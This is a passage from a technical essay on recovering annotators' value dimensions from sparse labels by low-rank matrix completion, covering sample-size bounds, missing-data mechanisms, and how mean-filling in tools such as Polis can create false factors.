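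Recht's bound is the only one of the three with an explicit constant, so it can be evaluated. With five factors, the lowest possible coherence and β close to 1, it requires about 38.5 million labels, far more than the table's 3 million cells. Even a single factor would require 7.7 million. For a square table with five factors, the bound exceeds the number of cells until the table reaches about 41,000 annotators and as many items.

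No theorem in the table can guarantee recovery for a project of this size, but 60,000 labels may still be enough, since the condition is sufficient and may be far from necessary. The number of labels the theorems require grows roughly with r(m + n), multiplied by logarithmic and coherence factors, while the number of cells grows with mn. Given Candès and Tao's lower bound, Recht's result can't be improved by more than a constant and one factor of log n.

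### Noisy labels

Annotators are inconsistent, so exact recovery is out of the question in practice, and the size of the error matters instead. When an analyst fits p free numbers to N labels by least squares, and the noise has variance σ², the average squared error of the fitted values is about σ²p/N. Putting in the count for a low-rank matrix gives

mean squared error ≈ σ² r(m + n) / N

Theorems on noisy matrix completion give an error of this order, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, for randomly placed labels and factors that are well spread out. In the 60,000-label project, r(m + n)/N is 17,500 / 60,000 = 0.29. If the noise has a standard deviation of one rating point, the typical error is the square root of 0.29, or 0.54 points. This figure is optimistic because it leaves out the logarithmic factor. A full factor of log(m + n) would multiply the squared error by about eight.

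In the small table, the factor moved the political labels up or down by one point. With normally distributed errors of 0.54 points, an analyst would get the direction right in about 97% of cells. If the factors together moved the labels by only 0.3 points, the analyst would get the direction wrong in about 29% of cells. So a number of labels that is more than enough for a sharp political division may be too few for a mild difference in taste.

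Recruiting more annotators has limited benefit because each new person adds five unknowns. With 40 labels from each of m annotators, the squared error is σ²(5/40 + 250/m). Doubling the number of annotators to 3,000 reduces the typical error from 0.54 to 0.46 points, and adding more can't bring it below 0.35. Asking the original 1,500 for 80 labels each takes the same total number of labels but reduces the error to 0.38. Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data*, reach a related conclusion for tests in which everyone answers every question. They show that estimating people's positions on a factor precisely requires the number of questions to grow as well as the number of people. They also show that knowing in advance which questions have zero loadings on which factors can remove the freedom to rotate the axes.

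Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, seem to recommend the opposite. They study how far a reward model's average error on its training data can differ from its average error over the whole population. With m raters who each make k comparisons, the main term of their bound shrinks with the square root of

(W/k + B) / m

where W is the average variance of the model's error within a person, and B is the variance of the average error between people. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first term, so the bound levels off, while more raters reduce both. For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest when each rater makes a single comparison.

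The two recommendations serve different purposes. A single comparison from each person can show whether a model works for the population, but it can't show where any of those people fall on five factors. Describing how annotators differ requires many labels from each one. Training error and population error can also both be large even when the gap between them is small.

### Yes-or-no labels and comparisons

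Many projects collect only yes-or-no labels. In *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012) assume a hidden low-rank matrix sets the probability of a yes in each cell. They show that on the order of rd binary labels are enough to recover a rank-r d × d matrix accurately, so the number of labels needed grows at the same rate as the number of free parameters in the matrix.

The model depends on annotators being somewhat unpredictable. If they said yes to everything with a positive value and no to everything else, doubling all the values would leave every label unchanged. The labels show how strong a preference is only because annotators sometimes answer against their weak preferences.

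Binary labels are much noisier than ratings, though. A yes-or-no label with probability p of being yes carries about as much information about the log-odds as a numerical rating with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4. By the earlier formula, the squared error in the 60,000-label project is then at least 4 × 0.29 = 1.17, and the typical error is 1.08 in log-odds. If someone is equally likely to say yes or no, the fitted model would typically estimate the probability of a yes as about 25% or 75%. The error is larger for items on which most people agree, because the equivalent noise variance rises to 11 when 90% of people say yes.

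*1-Bit Matrix Completion under Exact Low-Rank Constraint* (2015) fixes the rank instead of penalising the nuclear norm, and proves an error bound that shrinks faster as the matrix grows. The faster rate holds when the share of labelled cells stays constant. This condition is hard for volunteer programmes to meet. In the Community Notes matrix, that share fell from 0.14% to 0.006%.

Comparisons between two answers need a slightly different count. As each person's average reward cancels, 17,470 free numbers remain instead of 17,475. Bose and colleagues cite *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2014) and *Preference Completion* (2015) for the idea of a low-rank matrix of rewards behind people's comparisons. The second of these works from comparisons alone. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) estimates the reward matrix Θ by minimising

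−L(Θ) + λ‖Θ‖\*

where L is the log-likelihood of the observed choices. The penalty λ sets the exchange rate between fitting the choices and keeping the nuclear norm small, so raising it generally leaves fewer factors.

Pooling comparisons across people is unavoidable here because one person's 40 comparisons involve at most 80 of the 2,000 items, and linking all the items for that person would take at least 1,999 comparisons.

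*Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) drops the assumption that rewards are products of positions and loadings. Each person can have any sufficiently smooth preference function over the items' hidden features. The matrix of choice probabilities, with one column per pair of items, is then close to a matrix of modest rank R. This more general model has more unknowns to estimate, because their number grows with the number of pairs. With m people and n items, there are about R(m + n(n − 1)/2) unknowns, or roughly 2 million times R for 2,000 items.

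The number of comparisons their method needs from each person depends on R, the condition of the matrix and logarithmic terms, but not on the number of items. However, they derive this for a population about as large as the square of the number of items, which would be 4 million people in the running example. Their test on data from the video app Kuaishou kept to these proportions, with 780 users and 40 videos, which form 780 pairs. Each user compared about half of the pairs, so the simulation generated about 304,000 comparisons for 40 videos.

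Fan and colleagues bound the largest error in any cell as well as the average error. The bound on the largest error is useful for studying values because the average error across 1,500 people can be small even when the errors are large for the 15 who differ from everyone else.

### What text embeddings change

A factor model with separate loadings for each item needs r more parameters for every new item. In the simplest version of Bose and colleagues' model, the loadings come from the text through a shared matrix, so new items add no parameters. With embeddings of width 4,096 and eight basis directions, this matrix has 32,768 entries. The 1,500 annotators have eight weights each, which adds 12,000 and brings the total to 44,768. Each person's weights sum to one, so only seven of the eight are free.

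The shared matrix has fewer entries than separate loadings only above 4,096 items, because separate loadings on eight factors take eight numbers per item. With 2,000 items, it has about twice as many entries as the loadings it replaces. The reduction is large in PRISM, where separate loadings for the 68,371 answers would take almost 547,000 numbers and there is only one score per answer. The embedding model has about 1.5 scores for each of its numbers, which is workable but still few. This shortage of scores may help explain the gap between LoRe's training and held-out accuracy in Eldagla and colleagues' test.

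The model needs fewer labels because it assumes that each person's reward is a linear function of the embedding, and that all these functions lie in the same eight-dimensional space. The embedding must therefore represent anything people disagree about in a form that a weighted sum can capture. If it places sincere and sarcastic praise at nearly the same point, the model has to give them nearly the same reward, however many people label them. The relation between text and reward must also be the same in labelled and unlabelled texts. Assuming low rank alone would not require either condition.

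Bose and colleagues also describe versions that replace the linear map with a small neural network or adjust earlier layers of the language model. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-rank assumption to the model's own weights. Each person's adjustment to the weights is the product of a matrix that everyone shares and a personal one. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights and a rank of eight, the personal matrix alone has 32,768 entries, compared with eight weights per person in LoRe. The rank also no longer equals the number of value dimensions, because the reward need not be linear in the adjusted weights.

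Their theoretical guarantee includes a bias term that depends on how much people's preferences differ, and more labels don't remove it. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, their method predicted 74.65% of preferences correctly with Llama-3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. This is some evidence that the shared structure helps prediction, but it doesn't show that the shared directions are the ones along which people's values differ.

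### Assumptions about the mask

These results rely on the following assumptions about which cells have labels.

- The theorems of Candès and Recht, Candès and Tao, and Recht need MCAR in its strict form, with equal propensities and no link between cells apart from a fixed total. Giving every annotator exactly 40 random items departs from this harmlessly, because it spreads the labels more evenly. A feed that uses earlier labels to choose the next item is a more serious departure.
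- The mask is unrelated to the noise as well as to people's values. An annotator who skips an item whenever they feel unsure that day breaks this condition, even if they feel unsure about all topics equally often.
- Each person compares randomly chosen pairs in Fan and colleagues' model. People may differ in how many pairs they compare, but only within a fixed ratio.
- Barreto and colleagues draw raters at random from the population but let each rater have their own distribution of prompts. Their bound therefore tolerates people who choose their own subjects, and it covers only the kinds of prompt that those people would choose.
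- In an embedding model, the labelled texts have to vary in every direction of the embedding that matters for the unlabelled ones. If nobody labels answers about religion, their predicted rewards are extrapolations from other subjects.

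## What goes wrong when annotators choose their own items?

The recovery theorems assume that every cell is equally likely to have a label. Self-selection can break this assumption in four ways. Labels can be concentrated on certain people and items, or fall into groups that share no items. Annotators can pick items that touch on their values, or decide whether to submit a label based on what it would be. One dataset may have all four problems, but extra labels of the same kind help with only some of them.

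### Some cells count for more than others

A factor model minimises its error on the labelled cells, so on average each cell counts in proportion to its probability of being labelled. Suppose half of a project's 2,000 items are about politics and half are about tone. Each topic splits the annotators into two camps, one labelling a point higher and the other a point lower, and the two splits are unrelated. If 90% of the labels are on political items, a one-factor model of the political split has an average squared error of 0.1 on the labelled cells, leaving noise aside, while a one-factor model of the tone split has an error of 0.9. Over the complete table, both models have an error of 0.5. Testing on held-out labels would still favour the political model, because 90% of those labels are on political items too.

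Uneven coverage also makes the nuclear norm work less well as a penalty. Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2010), in *Collaborative Filtering in a Non-Uniform World*, simulated a 5,000 × 5,000 table containing two blocks, one 300 × 300 and the other 4,700 × 4,700, with no rows or columns in common. Each block received half of the 140,000 labels. The nuclear norm of a block grows with its size, so the large block's norm was about 16 times the small one's, although both had two factors of the same strength. No single penalty strength suited both blocks, because a strong penalty flattened the real factors in the large, sparsely labelled block and a weak one let the model fit noise in the small, dense block.

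In the worst case they describe, learning an n × n table this way takes on the order of n^(4/3) labels, compared with roughly n when the gaps are random. Limiting the rank directly would avoid the need for extra labels, but the search this requires is infeasible at realistic sizes.

Salakhutdinov and Srebro multiply each row by the square root of its share of the labels, do the same for each column, and take the nuclear norm of the result. In the simulation, this weighted norm reduced the lowest achievable squared error from 0.498 to 0.430. On Netflix film ratings, where some users had rated over 10,000 films and others fewer than five, it reduced the typical error of a 30-factor model from 0.9235 to 0.9105 stars. The weighting penalises prolific users more than those who rated few films. This seems backwards, since prolific users supply the most data, and Salakhutdinov and Srebro call it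 unorthodox. A slightly milder weighting reduced the error further, to 0.9091 stars.

*Learning with the Weighted Trace-norm under Arbitrary Sampling Distributions* (Foygel, Shamir and colleagues, 2011) proves a good error bound for the weighted norm, but the proof assumes that the annotator and the item behind each label are drawn independently of each other. Under this assumption, some people can label more than others and some items can be more popular, but everyone must favour the same items. Foygel and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic for Netflix, and it clearly fails if people choose items according to their values.

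They show the problem with an annotator who might label only one item, which nobody else would label. If that label appears on average once in a sample of 60,000, about 37% of samples miss it. The weighted norm of a table with 60,000 in that cell and zeros elsewhere is then no larger than that of a table of ones. A rating scale rules out such values, but even with bounded errors the guarantee improves only with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times under independence. Foygel and colleagues restore the better rate by averaging each person's and each item's share of the labels with an equal share, so that no weight is close to zero. Their bound still measures the error on cells drawn in the same way as the labels, so it gives little information about the cells that annotators avoid.

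Uneven coverage can also be an advantage. Coherence was a problem in the earlier example because one factor depended on 15 of the 1,500 annotators, who supplied only 600 labels. If each of them labelled 667 items instead of 40, every item would have an average of five labels from this group, for a total of about 10,000 labels. *Completing Any Low-rank Matrix, Provably* (2013) proves that on the order of n r (log n)² labels are enough to complete any n × n matrix of rank r, however coherent, if the entries are sampled according to leverage scores, which measure how much the factors depend on each row and column. According to *MC^2* (2016), a later paper on the same approach, this can reduce the number of labels by a factor of up to n/r, or 400 for five factors and 2,000 rows.

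Project organisers don't know the leverage scores in advance. The method proposed in the 2013 paper uses part of the budget for random labels, estimates the scores from those, and places the remaining labels accordingly. By the paper's own account, the estimates are poor when nearly all the leverage is concentrated in a few cells, which is when organisers most need them. Enthusiasts who label many items on their favourite subject might supply some of the extra coverage unprompted, provided they also label the items they disagree with.

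### Groups without shared items

In the project whose two camps label separate halves of the items, coverage is perfectly even within each half, but no labels connect the halves. The consequences are easy to see in a graph where each annotator and each item is a point, and each label is a line joining an annotator to an item.

With a single factor and no averages or noise, every label is a position times a loading, Y_ij = f_i g_j. Suppose Ana gives one item a 2, and Ben gives that item a 4 and a second item a 6. Ana would then give the second item 2 × 6 / 4 = 3. Longer chains of labels work the same way, so if the graph is connected and no label is zero, the labels determine the whole table.

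If the graph falls into separate components, an analyst can double every position in one component and halve its loadings without changing any label. This changes only the empty cells between that component and the others. Multiplying the positions and loadings by −1 instead reverses the sign of those cells. One overall scale and sign is conventional, so with c components, c − 1 relative scales and signs are undetermined. Adding labels within components doesn't fix this, so the left end of a factor in one group may correspond to the right end in another.

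Minimizing the nuclear norm can leave the missing labels undetermined. Suppose two annotators each label a different one of two items, both giving a 1, and the two empty cells hold x and y. If xy is at most 1, the square of the nuclear norm is 4 + (x − y)², so every x = y between −1 and 1 minimizes it. At x = 1 the annotators agree about both items, and at x = −1 they have opposite opinions. At x = 0 their opinions are unrelated, and the table has two factors instead of one. An algorithm that starts with zeros in the empty cells would leave them at zero.

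A connected graph isn't always enough either. In the small table from the beginning, Ana and Carla both labelled the unit conversion, and Ben and Dev both labelled the garbled summary, so all eight labels form one connected graph. But those two answers have zero loadings, so a person's position doesn't affect how they label them. Without them, the graph splits into Ana, Ben and the blunt answer on one side, and Carla, Dev and the hedged answer on the other. Giving the two pairs opposite signs produces the true table, while giving them the same sign produces the earlier alternative, in which the annotators differ only in leniency.

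Political scientists face this problem when they use votes to place legislators from two chambers on one scale. They link the chambers through members who have served in both or bills on which both have voted. In an annotation project, a few people who label items from both halves could provide the link. If the factor moves labels by one point and the noise has a standard deviation of one point, a single bridging label would give the wrong relative sign 16% of the time, even if everything else were known. Four labels together would give the wrong sign 2% of the time, and ten less than 0.1%. These figures assume that the bridging annotators take sides. If only moderates with positions near zero are willing to label both halves, their labels give almost no information about how the two scales line up.

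Learning more factors requires more bridging labels. With r factors, each component can have its own r × r transformation of the axes, so every component beyond the first adds r² undetermined numbers. Two components and five factors leave 25 undetermined numbers, and fixing them requires at least 25 well-placed bridging labels.

A connected table with several factors can also be loose inside. Singer and Cucuringu (2009), in *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory*, compare the problem to a framework of bars and joints. Four bars form a connected square, but someone can push it into a diamond until a diagonal bar makes it rigid. In a factor model, the labels play the part of the bars. A small change in the positions and loadings leaves a label unchanged if

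δf_i · g_j + f_i · δg_j = 0

Each label gives one such equation. For 1,500 annotators, 2,000 items and five factors, 60,000 labels give 60,000 equations in 17,500 unknowns. Changes of axes always satisfy these equations and account for 25 independent solutions. If there are no others, the framework is rigid, and any gradual change to the table changes at least one label. The answer is the same for almost all positions and loadings, so an analyst can run the test on random ones, using only the mask and an assumed number of factors. "Almost all" excludes the small table, where two loadings are exactly zero, and would exclude factors that concern only one topic.

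A rigid framework may still have more than one possible shape, so *A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak, 2015) distinguishes masks that leave a finite number of candidate tables from masks that leave exactly one. It gives conditions for both, and reports that a few additional labels are enough to reduce a finite number of candidates to one. If the labelled entries are chosen at random, each column needs on the order of r or log d labels, whichever is larger, where d is the number of rows. For 1,500 annotators log d is 7.3, so the project's 30 labels per item look ample, though this depends on the constant. *A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Király and Tomioka, 2012) uses algebraic geometry and graph theory to derive conditions for tables of any rank.

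These results apply to exact labels and show whether a solution is unique, but don't provide a way to find it. *Matrix Completion from General Deterministic Sampling Patterns* (2023) criticises two of the main papers on fixed masks for offering no practical algorithm. It adds that some practical methods exist, but their guarantees cover only a weighted error, so they don't ensure accuracy over the entire table.

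### Choices that follow values

Annotators who pick items according to their values don't necessarily spoil the labels they give. Suppose the probability that Ana labels an answer depends on her position and the answer's loadings, but not on the noise in the label. Then

E[Y_ij | labelled] = μ + a_i + b_j + Σ_k f_ik g_jk

This is the same as the average without selection, so each label is right on average for its own cell. But an average over several cells can still be wrong. With the small table's propensities of 90% for the political answer an annotator agrees with and 10% for the other, the labels on the blunt answer average (0.9 × 4 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) / 2 = 4.2 in expectation, although the average over all four annotators would be 3. A model with the right factors can correct this, because it attributes the high labels to Ana's and Ben's positions instead of the quality of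 the answer.

A person's leniency can be separated from their position only if they label items with different loadings. If someone labels only items with a loading of +1, their labels reveal only the sum of the two, a_i + f_i, however many items they label. The table shows how precisely 40 labels determine a person's position if the loadings are +1 or −1, the item averages are known and the noise has a standard deviation of one point.

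| Labels on items with loading +1 | Labels on items with loading −1 | Standard error of the position |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.16 |
| 36 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 39 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0 | Position undetermined |

Forty labels split 36 to 4 are worth about as much as 14 split evenly. More labels in the same proportions would make up for the loss, except in the last row.

Most methods also pull annotators with few informative labels towards the average position. This is sensible when labels are missing at random. But if someone skipped every answer they disagreed with, the skipping is a sign of a strong position, and the method still moves them towards the average.

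In *Matrix Completion with Data-Dependent Missingness Probabilities*, Bhattacharya and Chatterjee (2021) show that MNAR gaps of this kind need not prevent recovery. In their model, the chance of seeing a cell is an unknown function of its true value. They call this "self-masking", but it is selection on the factors because the noise doesn't affect which cells are seen. Their estimate approaches the true table as the table grows, provided that the function varies smoothly and is never zero, the rank stays limited, and the cells are filled independently. Two different low-rank tables therefore can't both explain a large dataset, since the estimate would have to be close to both.

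The result gives little information about sparse projects, because its bound on the squared error contains the factor 12/δ², where δ is the lowest propensity. If every propensity were 2%, this factor would be 30,000, even though the values lie between −1 and 1.

### Cells that never get a label

Positivity, the condition that every cell could have received a label, fails by design in some projects. In PRISM, a participant's propensity to label answers to anyone else's messages is normally zero. A platform's feed may never show certain notes to certain users. When annotators choose their own items, zero propensities are harder to identify, because someone who avoids a subject on principle looks the same in the data as someone who would eventually label it.

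The mask can't show whether a propensity is zero or just very small. In the two-camp project, 1.5 million cells would hold one camp's labels on the other camp's items. If all of them are empty, the propensity could be zero, or it could be as high as two in a million without making the empty cells surprising. A propensity of one in 10,000 would satisfy positivity and produce 150 labels on average, but each label would have to stand for 10,000 cells. Corrections that weight labels by their rarity depend heavily on such labels.

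A factor model can sometimes recover a cell without positivity by using other people's labels. In *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*, Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2026) work out when this is possible for a single cell. Suppose Ana would never open a certain item. The analyst needs a group of annotators who did label it, and a set of other items that Ana and everyone in the group labelled. If Ana's labels on the shared items equal half of Ben's plus half of Carla's, apart from noise, then the same mixture of Ben's and Carla's labels on the missing item estimates hers.

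A weighted mixture of other annotators' labels can predict Ana's label on an item she didn't label if two conditions hold. First, her position on the factors must be a weighted combination of theirs. The weights can be negative or larger than one, so people with mild views can stand in for someone with strong ones, although scaling up their labels also scales up the noise. But if everyone in the group is neutral on a factor, they can't stand in for someone who isn't. Second, the missing item's loadings must be a weighted combination of the loadings of the items that Ana and the group have both labelled, so labels on unit conversions can't predict an opinion on immigration. If a project's annotators form two camps with no items in common, these conditions can't be met when predicting one camp's labels on the other camp's items, because nobody who labelled those items shares any items with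 the person whose label is missing.

Agarwal and colleagues replace an assumption about the mask with assumptions about the opinions. They still need the noise in the labelled cells to average zero, given the mask and everyone's positions and loadings, and they call this assumption fundamentally untestable.

### Choices that follow the label itself

The assumption fails when the label itself influences whether the annotator submits it. Write p(Y) for the probability of submitting a label with the value Y. The average submitted label is then

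E[Y | labelled] = E[Y p(Y)] / E[p(Y)]

The expected submitted label differs from E[Y] whenever Y is correlated with p(Y), the probability of submitting it. Suppose an annotator would rate an answer 2 on half of all days and 4 on the other half, and submits a 2 with a probability of 10% and a 4 with a probability of 30%. The submitted label averages (0.5 × 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 4 × 0.3) / 0.2 = 3.5, half a point above the true average of 3. Adding more annotators with the same habits would not remove this bias.

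The distortion depends on how p(Y), the probability of submitting a label, varies with the label's value Y. If the noise is normal with variance σ² and p(Y) is proportional to e^(βY), each submitted label is too high by βσ² on average. When the noise variance is the same everywhere, this shift adds a constant to the table, which the overall average absorbs without changing the factors. If the variance is larger for certain combinations of people and items, the shift is larger for them too and may look like a preference.

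Annotators who mostly submit strong opinions, as at LaunchCast, cause a different error. If the chance of submitting a label Y is proportional to e^(γ(Y − c)²), where c is the middle of the scale, the average submitted label is 1/(1 − 2γσ²) times as far from c as the average would be if everyone submitted. With γ = 0.1 and σ = 1, annotators are 1.5 times as likely to submit a label two points from the middle as one exactly in the middle, and all disagreements look 25% larger than they are.

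Whether a choice counts as following values or the label depends partly on the analyst's model, because anything the fitted factors leave out ends up in the noise. When annotators choose answers for their humour, they are selecting on a factor if the model includes one for humour. If the analyst fits only a political factor, the same behaviour becomes selection on the label, and the labels are no longer right on average given the model. Sportisse and colleagues model selection on the noisy label directly, using a logistic curve for the chance that a label is missing.

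### Two tables behind the same labels

Two complete sets of labels can both match every label a project has collected, even though only one contains a value dimension. Suppose two camps of 100 annotators each can agree or disagree with two statements. In each camp, 40 people label each statement, with 30 agreeing and 10 disagreeing. The table shows two ways to fill in the 60 missing labels for each statement in each camp.

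| Camp and statement | Labels the project has | Gaps in table A | Agreement in table A | Gaps in table B | Agreement in table B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp 1, statement 1 | 30 agree, 10 disagree | 45 agree, 15 disagree | 75% | 50 agree, 10 disagree | 80% |
| Camp 1, statement 2 | 30 agree, 10 disagree | 45 agree, 15 disagree | 75% | 20 agree, 40 disagree | 50% |
| Camp 2, statement 1 | 30 agree, 10 disagree | 45 agree, 15 disagree | 75% | 20 agree, 40 disagree | 50% |
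| Camp 2, statement 2 | 30 agree, 10 disagree | 45 agree, 15 disagree | 75% | 50 agree, 10 disagree | 80% |

In table A, the camps don't differ, and 40% of people submit a label whatever their opinion. In table B, each camp prefers its own statement. On that statement, 37.5% of the camp's members who agree and 50% of those who disagree submit a label. On the other statement, the rates are 60% and 20%. All these propensities are well above zero, so positivity doesn't help tell the tables apart. Ten times as many annotators wouldn't help either, because every count would be ten times larger.

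If we assume nothing about who leaves items unlabelled, agreement in each group could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. If the table were only 2% full, with the same three-to-one majority among the labels, the range would be 1.5% to 99.5%.

One of the tables can be ruled out by adding an assumption that doesn't come from the labels. If both camps submitted labels at the same rate for a given statement and opinion, equal counts would imply equal agreement, and only table A would remain possible. Sportisse and colleagues make an assumption of this kind by letting their curve differ between items but not between people. The assumption would be wrong if one camp were more eager than the other to voice disagreement.

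Gao and Owen (2016), in *Efficient moment calculations for variance components in large unbalanced crossed random effects*, likewise conclude that observed values can't show how different the missing ones would be without untestable assumptions about the missing data. Paying people to fill in some of the missing ratings would supply new evidence, but Gao and Owen warn that some people would refuse and others might answer inaccurately if forced.

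## How can selective labelling create a value dimension that does not exist?

A spurious dimension is a factor that an analyst finds in the labelled cells but that is absent from the complete matrix. It can come from the numbers that software puts into empty cells, from annotators who submit some labels more readily than others, or from people who never join the project.

### Filling the gaps with zeros

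Principal components analysis (PCA) is the standard way to extract factors from a complete table, but it can't handle empty cells. The quickest remedy is to put a zero in each of them. Let M be the table of average labels and P the table of propensities. As long as the choice to label doesn't depend on the noise, the average content of a cell after filling is

p_ij × m_ij + (1 − p_ij) × 0 = p_ij m_ij

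The expected table is therefore P∘M, the cell-by-cell product of propensities and opinions. This product can contain more factors than the opinions do. If P is a sum of patterns u_a v_aᵀ and M is a sum of patterns f_b g_bᵀ, then

P∘M = Σ_a Σ_b (u_a ∘ f_b)(v_a ∘ g_b)ᵀ

Each pairing of a labelling pattern with an opinion pattern adds one term, so the filled table can have a rank as high as rank(P) × rank(M).

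Suppose four annotators all agree with four statements, two about housing and two about health. If agreement is coded as 1, the complete table is all ones, and its only nonzero singular value is 4. Now suppose two of the annotators follow housing and two follow health. Each has a 90% chance of labelling any statement on their own topic and a 10% chance of labelling any statement on the other. Filling the missing labels with zeros gives the following expected table.

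| | Housing 1 | Housing 2 | Health 1 | Health 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator who follows housing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Each annotator who follows health | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

This table has two nonzero singular values. The larger is 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.0 and reflects the general agreement. The other is 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.6, and its pattern separates the housing followers from the health followers. An analyst would conclude that each pair favours its own topic, even though all four people agree with everything. If everyone had labelled a random half of the statements, the expected table would have only one nonzero singular value, 2.0.

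In a large table, the false factor stands out from random variation in the mask. In the 60,000-label project, the same nine-to-one preference for one's own topic would give the false factor a singular value of about 28, while chance variation in which cells have labels would produce values of up to about 12.

A false dimension can appear even when labelling doesn't depend on topic. Suppose busy annotators label 90% of the popular statements and 30% of the obscure ones, while the others label 30% and 10%. These propensities have rank 1, so if every true rating is 1, filling the gaps with zeros doesn't change the table's rank. But subtracting the row and column averages leaves 0.1 or −0.1 in each cell, in a pattern that suggests busy people especially like popular statements. Coverage can vary far more than in this example. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* models which ratings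 are observed using hidden factors that may differ from those behind the ratings themselves, and estimates that the highest propensity in the Yahoo! data is about 24,000 times the lowest.

### Filling the gaps with averages

Many analysts fill each gap with the average of the labels that the item received. When PCA subtracts the item averages, every filled cell becomes zero, so the expected table is P∘(M − item averages). If everyone agrees, every entry in this table is zero and the false factor disappears.

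However, disagreements are still multiplied by the propensities. Suppose one housing follower and one health follower want more public spending and agree with all four statements, while the other two want less and disagree with all four. The item averages are zero, and the complete table has a single factor with a singular value of 4. The filled table again has singular values of 2.0 and 1.6, because reversing the signs in two rows doesn't change the singular values. If the analyst rotates the two factors by 45 degrees, one separates only the housing followers and the other only the health followers. Opinions on housing and on health would then seem to be two separate dimensions, although anyone's view on one perfectly predicts their view on the other.

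The error can be worse if people prefer to label what they agree with. *Exploiting Observation Bias to Improve Matrix Completion* (Jedra, Mann and colleagues, 2023) studies a model in which the same hidden factors determine people's opinions and how likely they are to label each item.

A version of their model with two real dimensions places annotators and items evenly around a circle. The label is cos Δ, where Δ is the angle between the annotator and the item, so it runs from 1 for full agreement to −1 for full disagreement. The propensity is proportional to 1 + cos Δ. The labels that an item receives then average ½, and after mean-filling and centring, the table is proportional to

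(1 + cos Δ)(cos Δ − ½) = ½ cos Δ + ½ cos 2Δ

The first term contains the two real dimensions, and the second adds two false ones of equal strength. On the false dimensions, people with exactly opposite opinions have the same position, because those who disagree most with an item never label it and their gaps are filled with the average, while those who disagree less strongly supply the low labels. Jedra and colleagues leave the gaps unfilled and use the mask to work out which people and items are similar. On data from a smartphone lock-screen service, they report an error 28 times smaller than that of a standard method.

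### Mean-filling in Polis

The consultation software Polis codes an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0 (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). When a participant hasn't seen a comment, it fills in the average vote on that comment. PCA then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, and a clustering algorithm looks for two to five opinion groups on it. The map therefore has two axes and at least two groups even if people differ along only one dimension, or hardly at all.

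Participants with few votes have average values in most of their cells, which puts them near the centre. If someone votes on a random share q of the comments, their expected position is q times as far from the centre as it would be with a full set of votes. To compensate, the software multiplies each position by

√(C / C_p)

where C is the number of comments and C_p is the number on which the participant voted. Multiplying by C / C_p would cancel the shrinkage on average, but in Small and colleagues' tests it was too aggressive early on, since it makes strong assumptions about later votes from the first few.

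The square root cancels only part of the shrinkage. In the Taiwanese ridesharing consultation, the average participant voted on 10.57 of 197 comments. If those comments were a random selection, that participant would appear at 23% of their full distance from the centre, while someone with the same views and 100 votes would appear at 71%. The first person could look like a moderate, and the clustering algorithm might split people who share the same views into two groups according to how much they voted.

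Small and colleagues point out two further problems with the correction. Polis tends to show comments with high loadings first, so the first votes reveal more about a person's position than the formula assumes. For instance, if the first 10% of comments carry 40% of the squared loadings, a participant who votes on only those comments is placed at 0.4 × √10 = 126% of their full distance. A bug also counted comments that moderators had removed as if participants had voted on them, which weakened the correction in heavily moderated consultations. Small and colleagues planned to fix the bug in a later release.

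The scaling can't remove a false axis, because PCA has already chosen the axes by then and the scaling changes only how far people are from the centre, not their direction. Polis has some protection because its routing doesn't favour comments that a particular participant is likely to agree with. But comments also arrive over time. Suppose half of the participants vote when only half of the comments exist and don't return, while later participants spread the same number of votes over all the comments. If both camps are equally common among early and late participants, mean-filling creates a false axis 38% as strong as the single real one.

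Polis also drops participants with fewer than seven votes, a limit that Small and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". This stops people with hardly any votes from crowding the centre of the map. But if supporters of one side tend to leave sooner, the rule removes more people from that side.

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, says mean-filling is arguably crude and notes that PCA is not designed for binary data. He also objects on democratic grounds that filling a gap attributes an attitude to someone who never expressed it. More accurate predictions would reduce the number of false axes, but they wouldn't answer this objection.

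### False groups in genetics and cell biology

Biologists use PCA in much the same way, with individuals or cells as rows and genetic measurements as columns. They can sometimes check whether a group is real.

In population genetics, filling gaps with the mean pulls individuals with many missing markers towards the centre of the plot, where they look like the offspring of two populations. *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* accepts filling with zeros when testing for any population structure, provided the data are missing at random. But it warns that informative gaps, where a marker's value affects whether it is missing, are extremely common in genetic data. For example, markers at which an individual has two different variants are harder to read than those at which both are the same.

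*Incomplete bioinformatic filtering and inadequate age and growth analysis* traces a published finding about fish to missing data. The finding was that two populations differed genetically in 2003 but had become alike by 2015. In a PCA of the original data, the 2003 sample from one population was clearly separate from the other three samples. When the researchers kept only the markers present in more than half of that sample, its points overlapped completely with the others. An analysis of the same fish with a different type of genetic marker also found the two populations alike in 2003.

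*RADpainter and fineRADstructure* reports a PCA of a mask that recorded only whether each marker was present. The samples clustered by laboratory batch and by subspecies, so the mask reflected both a processing artifact and a real biological difference. The paper's own method for comparing individuals didn't reproduce the batch clusters. A factor in the mask is therefore a reason to suspect distortion, but it doesn't necessarily distort every analysis.

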